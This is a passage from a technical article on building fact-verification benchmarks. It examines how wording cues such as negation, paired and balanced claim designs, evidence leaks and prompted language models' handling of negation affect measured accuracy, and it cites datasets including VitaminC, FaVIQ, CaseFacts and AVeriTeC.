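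Here the two assumptions correspond to the claim, because they stay the same while the correct answer changes. According to the proof, a model given only the assumptions should score 50%. With only the assumptions, BERT had reached 71% on the original items, but on the paired items it averaged 50.1% and never exceeded 50.2%. Adding the reason, which also stays the same, made no difference.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is a fair description of this model, but the result doesn't show that a similar model couldn't learn the task. BERT had only 1,210 training items, and a quarter of the runs failed to train at all. It had also trained on items where the word "not" helped predict the answer, so training did little to make it learn anything harder.

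Pairing can also make a task hard to learn. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the data, added the opposed conclusions only to the training set, and its neural models then did no better than guessing. The suggested reason was that a conclusion and its negation are worded so similarly that the models couldn't tell them apart. When two items differ by one word, a low score doesn't show whether a model reasoned badly or missed the word.

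### What word overlap can still solve

The proof does not cover rules that compare the claim with the evidence, even simple ones. Suppose an editor changes "The film grossed $24.9 million" to "The film grossed $26.3 million", and an annotator writes one claim for each version by copying the sentence. The rule "answer *supported* if the claim's number appears in the evidence" labels all four claim-evidence pairs correctly without requiring any understanding of grosses, or even of numbers.

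VitaminC's annotators therefore avoided copying values where they could. They might instead write a claim that sets a bound:

| | Evidence: "The film grossed $24.9 million." | Evidence: "The film grossed $26.3 million." |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim:** The film grossed more than $25 million. | Refuted | Supported |
| **Claim:** The film grossed less than $25 million. | Supported | Refuted |

The number 25 appears in neither sentence, and each claim shares the same words with both. Any measure of word overlap is therefore the same for both items in a row, so a rule based on overlap can reach at most 50% accuracy.

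A rule that checks whether the numbers are close also fails. Because 24.9 is much nearer to 25 than 26.3 is, such a rule might accept both claims in the first column and reject both in the second, getting two of the four right. To do better, a model has to work out which number is larger and what "more than" requires.

Even these items could leave a shortcut that uses both the claim and the evidence. Box-office totals and death tolls only go up, and an updated sentence often carries a later date. A model could learn to answer "supported" when the claim contains "more than" and the evidence looks recent, or when the claim contains "less than" and the evidence looks old. It would label all four items correctly without comparing any numbers. To check for this, a builder can mask the numbers being compared in the claims and evidence, then train a new model on the masked text. If no such shortcut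 remains, the new model's accuracy should be close to 50% on fully paired items where only the number matters.

Measuring how much an existing model depends on overlap is harder. Changing the label while keeping the overlap fixed requires changing something else, which may itself cause errors. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give an example from NLI in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested it on items where the hypothesis takes most or all of its words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. The model labeled 93.6% of these items correctly when they came from MultiNLI, but only 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers". Similarly, some of the FEVER-trained ALBERT's errors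 on VitaminC may come from unfamiliar phrasing rather than reliance on overlap or on the claim alone.

### Training on edited claims, testing on edited evidence

The rule of accepting numbers that are close appeared in a real model in 2026. Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on QuanTemp, a collection of real-world claims about numbers. They included many copies of the claims with the numbers altered but the evidence unchanged. This made the model very accurate on altered claims. They then tested it on VitaminC, where the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes.

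They kept only supported and refuted items from real revisions that change a number, which left 11,887 test items, including 5,227 contrastive pairs. They reported both ordinary accuracy and pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model labels both items correctly. A claim-only model has a pair accuracy of zero and random guessing has 25%, so pair accuracy separates weak models from good ones better than ordinary accuracy does.

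Dropping the *not enough information* items left some claims unpaired but hardly weakened the guarantee. There are 6,650 supported items and 5,237 refuted ones. If no item belongs to two pairs, 1,433 items are unpaired, all but 10 of them supported. A claim-only rule could then score at most 56.0%, compared with 55.9% for always answering "supported".

| Training data | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
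|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 90.96% | 84.25% |
| QuanTemp with altered claims | 78.35% | 54.45% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at noticing altered evidence. In 31.5% of the pairs it accepted the claim when the evidence refuted it, about twice as often as it made the opposite mistake. For example, it took "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that something "grossed more than $25 million". Aarnes and Setty infer that it was checking whether the two numbers were roughly equal. That check worked on the altered claims because their numbers had been moved away from those in the evidence.

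Flipping claims leaves this shortcut, and no claim-only test can find it, because the model needs the evidence to use it. Explaining the problem in the prompt recovered only about half of the lost pair accuracy. Training on revised evidence didn't fully solve the problem either. The model trained only on VitaminC scored 80.86% on QuanTemp's original and altered claims, compared with 97.52% for the model trained on QuanTemp. The model trained on both datasets did well on both, so a benchmark meant to test the whole skill should vary the claim in some items and the evidence in others.

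Two details make the differences in the table look larger than they are. First, QuanTemp's evidence has a median length of 535 words and VitaminC's has a median of 26, so the QuanTemp-trained model was tested on much shorter text than it was trained on. This mismatch would exaggerate the model's deficit, although Aarnes and Setty argue that it makes the deficit a conservative estimate. Second, the untrained model gave 704 answers in an unusable format, and the scoring counted them as errors. It was 96.68% accurate on the rest, so much of its gain from training on VitaminC may have come from learning the answer format. Neither detail explains the lopsided errors.

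### Whether balancing is worth the trouble

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that dataset builders can't remove every misleading correlation by balancing their data, and shouldn't try to. They start with four film reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. As with the four Welsh temperature claims, combinations of words predict the label although single words don't. A model that memorizes "very good" as positive will get "not very good" wrong.

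The obvious next step is to balance phrases as well, but Schwartz and Stanovsky show that this can remove everything a model could learn from the data. The function XOR, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output by itself, but the two together determine it. To balance the combinations, a builder would have to add each one again with the wrong output, which would make the output impossible to predict. The same happens to any data set once the balancing covers combinations as long as its longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

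In fact verification, pairing comes close to removing claim-only shortcuts while leaving the task learnable. It balances the labels for each whole claim, and so for every word, phrase and longer combination inside it, but leaves intact the combinations of claim and evidence that the task depends on. When two claims are crossed with two pieces of evidence, the four labels in effect form an XOR table, with claim and evidence as the inputs. Models trained on VitaminC reach high pair accuracy, which shows that plenty of learnable signal remains. The objection to balancing still applies in a weaker form, because word overlap and closeness of numbers are also combinations of claim and evidence, and pairing doesn't remove them by itself.

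Their second argument is that balancing discards knowledge a reader needs. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is usually means the current one, and a model should have a default answer when the context is ambiguous. If a builder balances the training data to remove all such associations, the model can't learn these defaults.

This argument applies to training sets. A paired test set leaves a model's knowledge intact and gives no credit for using it in place of the evidence, which is the purpose of the test. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, and they recommend that dataset builders put their effort into large test sets. Training only on paired claims does harm a model, because it teaches the model that a claim's plausibility is unrelated to its label, which is false outside the benchmark. Plausibility is useful when the evidence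 is thin, unless the system can decline to answer, which Schwartz and Stanovsky would often prefer. Accuracy on a paired benchmark is therefore also a poor estimate of a system's accuracy on the claims people actually make.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that words unrelated to the label are very rare in natural text. In a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, negation and adjectives are both uninformative only if negated and plain sentences are equally common in good and bad reviews, and a larger grammar needs more such coincidences. Pairing doesn't depend on such coincidences because it repeats each claim word for word. But Eisenstein also notes that a word can be uninformative by itself and still affect the label, as when adding "not" to a sentence in the balanced grammar reverses the verdict.

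Pairing shouldn't aim to produce a model that ignores "not", because removing negation from a sentence usually changes the label. But the presence of negation doesn't determine the label, so Joshi and colleagues would call it necessary but not sufficient. They also found that training on balanced data doesn't make a model equally accurate with and without such a feature. Lower accuracy on the negated claims of a paired benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, since those claims may be harder. The direction of the errors is more informative. A model that still treats "not" as a sign of falsehood will reject supported negated claims more often than it accepts refuted ones.

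## Writing or finding false claims that read like true ones

Pairing requires both evidence that supports a claim and evidence that refutes it. Wikipedia's edit history supplied both for VitaminC, but a court issues one ruling in a case and a research article reports one set of results. When only one kind of evidence is available, a claim-only model can still use the wording to predict the label, so the benchmark's builders have to make the false claims read like the true ones. They can control how people or models turn true claims into false ones, or find false claims that weren't made that way.

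### Shortening the flips to match the true claims

In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) used language models to write 6,294 claims about US Supreme Court law from expert summaries of 3,299 cases. A Qwen3 model wrote true claims in everyday language, without party names or phrases such as "the court found". A Gemma 3 model then wrote false versions, following instructions to make each one plausible but wrong given the facts of the case, rather than just insert "not". Some claims have a third label, *overruled*, because a later case overturned the ruling behind them.

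The first flips averaged 212 characters and often contained conditions such as "unless". Putta and colleagues saw that a model could pick out the false claims by their length or detail alone, so they had Gemma rewrite each flip as a short general principle that kept the false message but dropped names, dates and conditions. The average length fell to 108 characters, about the same as for the supported claims.

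Matching true and false claims on length removes only the length cue. "Schools may require drug tests for student athletes" and "Schools may never test student athletes for drugs" differ in length by two characters, but a model could still guess that the second is false from the word "never" if that word occurred mostly in false claims.

The rewriting may have added a cue. Putta and colleagues rewrote only the false claims, so the supported ones kept their conditions, such as the exceptions common in legal rules. If "unless" and "if" are now more common in supported claims, a classifier can learn that a condition means *supported*, the reverse of the original cue.

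The choice of models is another possible source of shortcuts. Qwen wrote the supported claims and Gemma wrote the refuted ones, and Proebsting and Poliak found that each language model has its own characteristic phrases. A classifier that can tell the two models' writing apart can predict most of the labels. Putta and colleagues used two model families so that no model would judge its own claims. That's a good reason to have one model write a claim and another judge it, but it doesn't justify using different models to write the true and false claims.

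A model trained on the claims alone would show how much these cues matter, but *CaseFacts* doesn't report one. The closest result is from GPT-4o, which labeled 60.0% of the 500 test claims correctly without the case summaries, compared with 56% for always answering "supported". GPT-4o wasn't trained on the benchmark, though, so its score doesn't show how much a model could learn from the cues. The benchmark's 5,794 training claims are enough to train a claim-only model and find out.

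Shortening a claim can also make its label wrong. "Schools may test athletes for drugs only if they suspect a particular student" is false, but without the condition it becomes true. Gemma's instructions were to keep any detail that the meaning depended on. Two annotators then checked the test claims and accepted 177 of 195 refuted ones, and an attorney found no errors in a sample of 50. These checks didn't cover the training claims.

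Putta and colleagues caution that their false claims are still synthetic, while real legal misinformation often involves misreading a ruling or citing it out of context rather than negating it. Better wording wouldn't remove this limitation.

### Screening with a panel of model judges

Another option is to let a language model write claims freely and discard the bad ones afterwards. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 53,368 claims about 80 large databases. GPT-5 wrote the claims from questions with known answers. Three smaller models from other companies then checked whether each label was correct and whether the claim made sense by itself. A claim was discarded if it failed any model's check, which removed about 14% of the claims.

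The judges also checked for leaked information, but only in claims labeled *not enough information*. GPT-5 had received a list of the database's tables and columns to write those claims, and some of the names appeared in them. The judges flagged 11% of these claims for leaks. They did not check refuted claims this way, so a refuted claim that any reader could reject on sight would pass as long as its label was right.

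The prompt for refuted claims may have encouraged negation, since its worked example included three false claims, one containing "did not" and another "no longer". Theologitis and colleagues left examples out of the prompt for *not enough information* because they had found that examples push the model toward particular patterns, a concern that also applies to the refuted claims.

The claims labeled *not enough information* have a more obvious problem, because a reader can recognize two thirds of those in the test sets without opening the database. A third are counterfactuals, such as "If Pinecrest had opened a new K-12 campus in 2020", and another third are opinions, such as which town has the "most nurturing learning environment".

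Each test set has about 333 claims per label, including 111 hypothetical claims and 111 opinions. A rule that labels these 222 correctly and answers "refuted" to everything else would get 222 + 333 = 555 of 999 claims right, or 56%, if none of the other claims look hypothetical or subjective. Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 language models that could query the databases, and 17 scored below 55%.

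They also ran GPT-5 mini without the database, and it scored 36.7%, close to guessing. They reasonably take this as evidence that the model hadn't memorized the benchmark, but the test doesn't measure what a classifier could learn from the training labels.

There is little evidence that the panel works. Theologitis and colleagues tested it on 150 claims they had checked by hand, and it caught all four faulty ones. A panel that catches only half of all faulty claims would still catch all four one time in 16.

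Judges who are asked whether a reader could guess the label from the claim might catch absurd claims, but not most cues. A single claim with "did not" looks harmless, and only a count over many claims shows that the phrase occurs mostly with one label. Judges therefore can't replace a claim-only classifier.

### Rewriting, splitting and counting

A simple remedy for the problems in CaseFacts is to rewrite both true and false claims with the same model and the same prompt, which doesn't mention the label. Any quirks in the model's wording then affect both classes equally. This doubles the number of rewrites, and someone has to check the labels again because any rewrite can change a claim's meaning. Rewriting also doesn't remove cues in the content, such as a claim being sweeping or implausible.

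When the builder then divides the claims into training and test sets, a claim and its flip should stay in the same set, because separating them can inflate or deflate the score. A model that learned in training that schools may test athletes for drugs can reject the flip in the test set without evidence. A simple word-based classifier may instead copy the training claim's label and get the flip wrong, as Konior and colleagues found.

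Putta and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly keeping either the original claim or its flip. This discards half the written material, and the builder can no longer check whether a system gets both versions right. A builder who keeps both should treat each pair as one unit when calculating the margin of error.

Their rule separates individual facts rather than whole cases, so training and test claims can still come from the same ruling. Splitting by source document, as FEVER does with Wikipedia pages, is stricter but gives less control over the size of each split and its mix of labels.

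Finding a cue takes the least work while people are still writing claims. *FEVEROUS* (2021) introduces a successor to FEVER with 87,026 claims about sentences and tables in Wikipedia. Its builders measured agreement between annotators on random samples throughout construction, and *FEVEROUS* mentions steps to minimize biases and artifacts. Counting how often each word occurs with each label would be easy to add to these checks.

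A strong cue can be detected early in a benchmark's construction. Suppose a phrase occurs in 5% of the claims in a benchmark with two equally common labels, and 80% of its uses are in refuted claims. After *n* uses, its *z* is (0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*), or 0.6√*n*. It reaches 3 after 25 uses, which takes about 500 claims. A benchmark as large as FEVEROUS would reach that point with less than 1% of its claims written.

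The builder should then ask for more true claims that contain the phrase. Discouraging the phrase is riskier, because annotators may switch to other negations, as FEVER's seem to have done. Training a small claim-only classifier on each new batch would also catch combinations of words that predict the label.

### False claims from ambiguous questions

Flipping isn't the only source of false claims. *FaVIQ* gets them from questions that people typed into Google. Many such questions have more than one right answer. Somebody who asks when a film was made might mean the year of filming, 2000, or the year of release, 2001. An earlier data set had already split such questions into their separate meanings, each with its own answer, and FaVIQ's builders swapped the answers:

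| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| **The film was shot in …** | Supported | Refuted |
| **The film was released in …** | Refuted | Supported |

Each statement and each year occurs once in a true claim and once in a false one, so neither predicts the label by itself. The errors are also realistic, because the person who asked the question apparently hadn't noticed the distinction.

FaVIQ also words both classes in the same way, because a single model, T5, turned both the right and the wrong combinations into sentences. Its builders found no negations in a sample of 30 refuted claims, compared with 30% in a sample of 30 from FEVER. With a sample this small, FaVIQ's true rate could be as high as about 10%, but the difference from FEVER is unlikely to be due to chance.

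Most of FaVIQ's 188,000 claims come from ordinary questions with one answer. For these, the builders made false claims by combining the question with a wrong answer from a question-answering model. They then trained BART, a language model, with and without evidence:

| Claims | Claim only | Claim and retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported and refuted only | 79% | 90% |
| FaVIQ, ambiguous questions | 51.3% | 64.9% |
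| FaVIQ, ordinary questions | 59.4% | 74.6% |

Guessing scores 50% on both parts of FaVIQ, so the claims from ambiguous questions reveal almost nothing about their labels. The claims from ordinary questions reveal more, although the same model worded them. This is probably because a model's wrong answers differ systematically from right ones, for example by naming a better-known person, and identical rewriting doesn't remove such cues. Part of the gap may also exist because the ordinary questions supplied eight times as many training claims, which gave BART more opportunity to learn their cues.

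Getting the labels right may have made this cue stronger. When the builders took the question-answering model's top answer that didn't match the official one, 14% of those answers were also correct. Choosing at random from the top 50 instead cut this to 2%, and the builders then filtered out answers that meant the same as the official one. But lower-ranked answers are usually less plausible, so they are easier to reject without evidence. COVID-Fact's builders faced a similar trade-off when they set their filter.

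The biggest weakness of this method is the evidence. The claims weren't written from passages, so the builders had to find a passage for each claim automatically, and only 70 of 100 sampled passages were right. FaVIQ can therefore test a system that finds its own evidence, but it is a poor test of whether a system reads a given passage correctly. The fine distinctions also make labeling harder. People who checked a sample agreed with 92.7% of the labels for ambiguous questions and 97.3% for ordinary ones.

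There is some evidence that the resulting claims make better training data. On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, a model trained on FaVIQ scored 68.2%, while a model trained on FEVER scored 61.6%, barely above the 60.1% for always giving the most common label. The FEVER model scored slightly higher, at 63.4%, when its training data included claims labeled as not having enough information.

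### A game that rewards hard but checkable claims

*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) gave people a reason to write deceptive claims by turning the work into a game, which Google employees played. A writer receives a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim about it and marks the evidence. The screen shows which passages a search system would find for the claim and highlights the matching words, which discourages the writer from copying the source.

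Another player, the voter, then sees two claims and picks the one they think is false. The voter can earn up to 120 points, but loses some as time passes and for each piece of evidence requested. The writers receive the lost points if the voter chooses correctly, and nothing from the vote otherwise. Writers therefore earn the most points from claims that the voter can't judge on sight but can settle with the evidence, which are also the claims a benchmark needs.

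The game produced 12,968 claims, about half of them true. BERT scored 61.9% when given only the claims, compared with 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. Negation was rarely a cue for refuted claims. Among the ten two-word phrases most typical of refuted claims in the training set, only "has never" was negative, and it wasn't in the top ten for the development set.

BERT still did about 11 points better than guessing. Some of this lead may come from stored knowledge, and some from writers' habits that are harder to spot than negation. Eisenschlos and colleagues looked for claims that voters consistently got right without evidence and found none, so the remaining cues were probably too weak for people to use reliably.

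Some of the best claims use a clever paraphrase. One such claim is that critics of the novel *Sister Carrie* objected to it for "taking the Lord's title in vain", but according to the evidence, they objected because it never mentioned God. The claim contains no negation, sounds plausible and shares few words with the evidence.

Rewarding difficulty also rewards mistakes, because faulty claims are hard too. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models had got wrong. Two had the wrong label and two more lacked necessary evidence. Another label in the published examples is doubtful. The claim that animal hunts in Rome's Flavian Amphitheatre continued until the 10th century is labelled *refuted* because the evidence has them continuing "until at least 523", but strictly both could be true.

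Benchmark builders who use a game to collect claims should therefore have someone recheck the hardest ones. Given the correct evidence, BERT scored 78.1% on this data set and 93.3% on FEVER, and faulty items may account for a small part of that difference.

### Errors that language models make by themselves

A benchmark builder can also collect claims that are false by accident. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. For each question, they collected answers from two models drawn at random from a pool of eleven. They split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims, and three professional annotators checked every claim against web pages from approved sources.

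One of the refuted claims is "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee." Nothing in its wording suggests that it is false. A model wrote it in answer to a question, and the same procedure extracted both true and false claims, so the builders' own wording can't reveal which claims are false.

The main drawback is that each refuted claim cost about $57, because checking cost about $7.50 per claim and only 250 of the claims, or 13.1%, were refuted. The eleven models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, which would raise the cost per refuted claim.

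Natural errors can have cues of their own. The questions concern misinformation, so a correct answer often has to deny something. One supported claim, for example, is that "no decision" to abolish a gift tax exemption had been announced. If such denials are common, "no" will be associated with true claims in this data set rather than false ones. Claims from the same answer can also share a label, because a model that gets the main point wrong may build other statements on it. All claims about one question therefore belong in the same split.

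Niwa and colleagues gave six models the claims without evidence. Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.444 to 0.600, compared with 0.313 for random guessing. The scores mostly reflect facts about the subjects that the models had learned in training. A model trained on the claims alone would reveal more about cues, but 250 refuted claims may be too few for it to learn any but a strong cue.

### Claims that journalists have checked

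The most realistic false claims are those that people have spread. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. Annotators broke each investigation down into questions and answered them with evidence from the web. Besides the usual three labels, AVeriTeC has one for conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. Agreement on the labels was substantial (kappa 0.619) but lower than SciFact's (0.75).

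Fact-checkers selected these claims, though no benchmark builder edited them. Glockner and colleagues examined 20,274 claims from PolitiFact and found that the site increasingly picked false ones after 2016. In 2021, fewer than 10% of the claims it checked were true. A model that always answers "false" would therefore score high. Topics can also become cues for the label, since a claim about COVID-19 must date from the years when PolitiFact checked mostly false claims. Adding true claims from another source would balance the labels, but any difference in style between the sources would then become a cue.

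*ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labeled 53.2% of the AVeriTeC development set correctly when prompted with no evidence, compared with 75.2% for the best system that used evidence. The 53.2% is hard to interpret. Fact-checked claims are mostly false, so always answering "refuted" might do as well as GPT-4o, whereas it would score 25% if the four labels were equally common. GPT-4o's training data may also have included well-known rumors along with their verdicts.

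Evidence is a bigger problem for natural claims than wording. MultiFC, an earlier collection of fact-checked claims, came with search engine results. Glockner and colleagues found that these results leaked a fact-checker's verdict for 69.7% of its false claims. They then read the evidence for 100 claims where their automatic search had found no leaks, and found leaks in 32. Only 15 of the 100 had refuting evidence that wasn't leaked.

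Models learned to use the leaks. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT on the search results for PolitiFact claims in MultiFC, without showing it the claims themselves. It correctly labeled 59% of the items with leaked evidence but only 23% of the others. Adding the claim raised these figures by less than three percentage points. A claim-only test would not have revealed that the model could do well without the claim.

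Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC to avoid evidence published after the claim appeared. This blocks most leaks, but Niwa and colleagues point out that AVeriTeC excludes only the fact-check each claim came from. If another organization had already checked the same claim, its article could still serve as evidence. Anyone who builds a benchmark from published fact-checks should therefore also train a model on the evidence alone and compare its accuracy on claims with and without an earlier fact-check among their sources.

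## Shortcuts open to language models that were not trained on the benchmark

Many teams now test a language model on a benchmark by prompting it with an instruction, a claim and the evidence, without training it on the benchmark's claims and labels. Even if a claim-only test (see "Testing for cues, worked through on FEVER") finds strong cues in a benchmark, a prompted model may not be using them, because it wasn't trained on the labels that would teach it those cues.

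A language model that was not trained on the benchmark could still have learned the link between "not" and *refuted* from examples in the prompt or from its earlier training, or it might treat negated and odd-sounding claims as false in general. Some evidence supports each possibility, but little of it concerns negation in fact verification.

### Examples in the prompt

Prompts often include a few solved items to show the model what to do. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models pick up accidental features of these examples. They used seven two-label data sets, four of them for NLI, and usually put 16 examples in the prompt. They gave one label the longest examples available and the other the shortest. The models then did worse on new items whose length didn't fit the pattern. The effect generally appeared at around eight examples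 and grew with more. On one NLI data set, an average length difference of about three words or word pieces between the labels was enough to produce it.

The study tested length rather than negation, and its examples were as lopsided as possible. An ordinary prompt would show a weaker pattern. If 30% of refuted claims contain a negation, as in *FaVIQ*'s small sample from FEVER, a prompt with four refuted examples has a 76% chance of including at least one negated claim, but one or two may be too few for a model to learn the pattern. There is no direct evidence yet that prompted models learn "not means refuted" this way. A tester can easily avoid the risk by including a negated supported claim for every negated refuted claim in the prompt.

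### What the model saw in earlier training

A language model's training data may include web pages that contain a benchmark's claims and labels, or NLI data with similar cues. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models rely on how common words are when they judge whether one sentence follows from another, and that fine-tuning on NLI data increases this reliance. So a model can apply cues learned from one data set to another it has never seen. But this finding is about word frequency, and nobody has shown that a prompted model has learned FEVER's link between "did not" and *refuted*.

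Testers often check whether a model has already seen the source material by comparing its accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a benchmark of claims from materials science, reports nearly identical accuracy on both, which suggests that the models weren't recalling the papers behind the claims. They could still have used wording cues, because a tendency to judge claims containing "not" as false would work equally well on old and new claims.

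Testing models on recent claims doesn't rule out their use of stored knowledge either. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examines fact-checks published after six models' training data ended. Some of the claims were about historical events or long-standing policies, so the models could often judge them from facts they had already learned.

### Treating "not" as a sign of falsehood

A model might reject negated claims without having learned to do so from any particular benchmark. To find out, a tester needs negated claims of both kinds, because a model that misunderstands negation makes different mistakes from one that uses it as a cue:

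| What the model does with "not" | Negated claim that the evidence refutes | Negated claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Understands it | Refuted (right) | Supported (right) |
| Ignores it | Supported (wrong) | Refuted (wrong) |
| Takes it as a sign of falsehood | Refuted (right) | Refuted (wrong) |

If nearly all of a benchmark's negated claims are labeled "refuted", a model that predicts "refuted" whenever it sees a negation scores as well on those claims as one that understands negation, while a model that ignores negation scores badly.

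Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, come closest to running this test. They took 1,200 answers, dialogue replies and summaries from a benchmark that asks whether a text is faithful to its source or "hallucinated", meaning that it contains false or unfounded information. GPT-4o added one "not" to each text so that its label reversed, and the team checked the results. Half of the negated texts were faithful and half were hallucinated. These are the shares that four models judged correctly:

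| Model | Hallucinated, with "not" | Faithful, with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 6% |

This is the pattern expected from models that take "not" as a sign of falsehood. Models that ignored it would have done badly in both columns. Negation also clearly lowered overall accuracy. Llama 3 scored 66% to 78% on the three kinds of original text, but only 45% to 55% on the negated ones.

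The models may also have scored low on faithful texts because they rejected statements that were true but didn't answer the question, which can result from adding "not" to a wrong answer. Asking the four models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, but all four are small, and it may reliably help larger models.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added an obviously true phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of 3,000 NLI items, which left the correct labels unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Part of the drop probably occurred because the phrase was strange, since repeating affirmative filler such as "red is red" five times also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. GPT-4 may also have answered *neutral* because the premise didn't mention the color green. With step-by-step reasoning and solved examples, it scored 67.3% on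 the negated items.

More recent models still respond to some surface features. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested GPT-5.1 on 3,000 NLI items in which premise and hypothesis were very similar in meaning. Each of the three labels was correct for a third of the items, but the model answered *entailment* for 40.7% of them. They list eight features that still sway GPT-5.1, including a short hypothesis and words like "might". Negation isn't on the list, which is weak evidence that this model no longer uses it as a cue.

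Some models also seem to tend to reject claims whether or not they contain a negation. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five models claims from FEVEROUS without evidence, half supported and half refuted. Accuracy was between 61% and 64%. Llama 3.1 70B rejected 91% of the refuted claims, but also 66% of the supported ones. The claims were about facts in Wikipedia, so these figures don't show how much the models relied on wording and how much on facts learned in training.

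A model's judgment that a claim is false can also affect the search for evidence. Some systems ask a model to write a passage supporting the claim and then search for similar text. Bakke and Heggelund found that Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to write such a passage for a claim it judged false, though the system's final verdicts changed little.

### Two studies of how models process negation

Two papers from 2026 show that language models often fail to act on a negation. Neither tests claim verification, so they are evidence about whether models understand negation rather than whether they use it as a shortcut for judging claims.

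Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired ordinary questions with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid would be a suitable answer. They built 105,048 examples from six benchmarks, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and tested eight models. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, they checked whether its answer changed for the negated version.

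The answer changed only 28.9% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest rate, and 62.6% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, the highest. Among the commercial models, the rate was 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models were more likely to repeat their original answer, such as "Madrid", when they had been more confident in it.

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always chose one of the right type. They also favored certain answers, a tendency Yoon and colleagues call "negation bias". For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a given country's capital will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the country is France.

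The team traced the internal computation of four open models and found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative. In the failures they examined, these changes occurred but were too weak to change the answer. They then trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident. Its answer-change rate rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five. The questions are odd enough that a person might take "not" for a typo, so the rates may overstate how often models miss a negation in an ordinary sentence.

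*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses more natural prompts. They are 648 pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each sentence, the study compared the scores that six open models gave to a right and a wrong next word. The models scored the right word higher in 92% to 97% of the positive sentences, but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

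However, adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. The models had detected the negation, but its effect was often too small to change which word ranked first. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the failures to later parts of the network that promote words associated with the phrase, such as "bird" after "fly". Switching off some of those parts raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. This was the best result among all the layers tested, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

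If a model made these mistakes in fact verification, it would treat "Obama never visited the UK" much like "Obama visited the UK". Given evidence of a visit, it would wrongly accept the flipped claim, which would lower its score on a benchmark with many flipped claims. A model that used negation words as a cue to reject a claim would get this one right. Yoon and Zhou's results therefore don't suggest that negated claims inflate the scores of prompted models.

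*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". Changing "not likely" to "unlikely" to remove a cue may therefore also make the claim easier or harder to understand.

### Checking only the most prominent part of a claim

Even a model that understands negation and ignores every wording cue can take a shortcut on flipped claims. Benchmark builders usually flip a claim by changing one prominent element, such as a number, a trend or a name, so the model can compare that element with the evidence and skip the rest of the claim.

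Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, define this shortcut formally. Suppose a claim *c* has parts *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ. Its most prominent part, *c*\*, is the one that the evidence addresses most directly, without a reader having to combine several pieces of evidence. In practice this is usually the claim's main statement. They compare two rules:

- **Full checking:** accept *c* only if the evidence supports every part.
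- **Prominent-part checking:** accept *c* if a single piece of evidence supports *c*\*, and otherwise reject it.

For example, suppose a trial report states that a drug lowered blood pressure by 14 points in women and 10 points in men.

| Claim | Full checking | Prominent-part checking |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure, and women responded more than men. | Accept | Accept |
| The drug **raised** blood pressure, and women responded more than men. | Reject | Reject |
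| The drug lowered blood pressure, and **men responded more than women**. | Reject | Accept |

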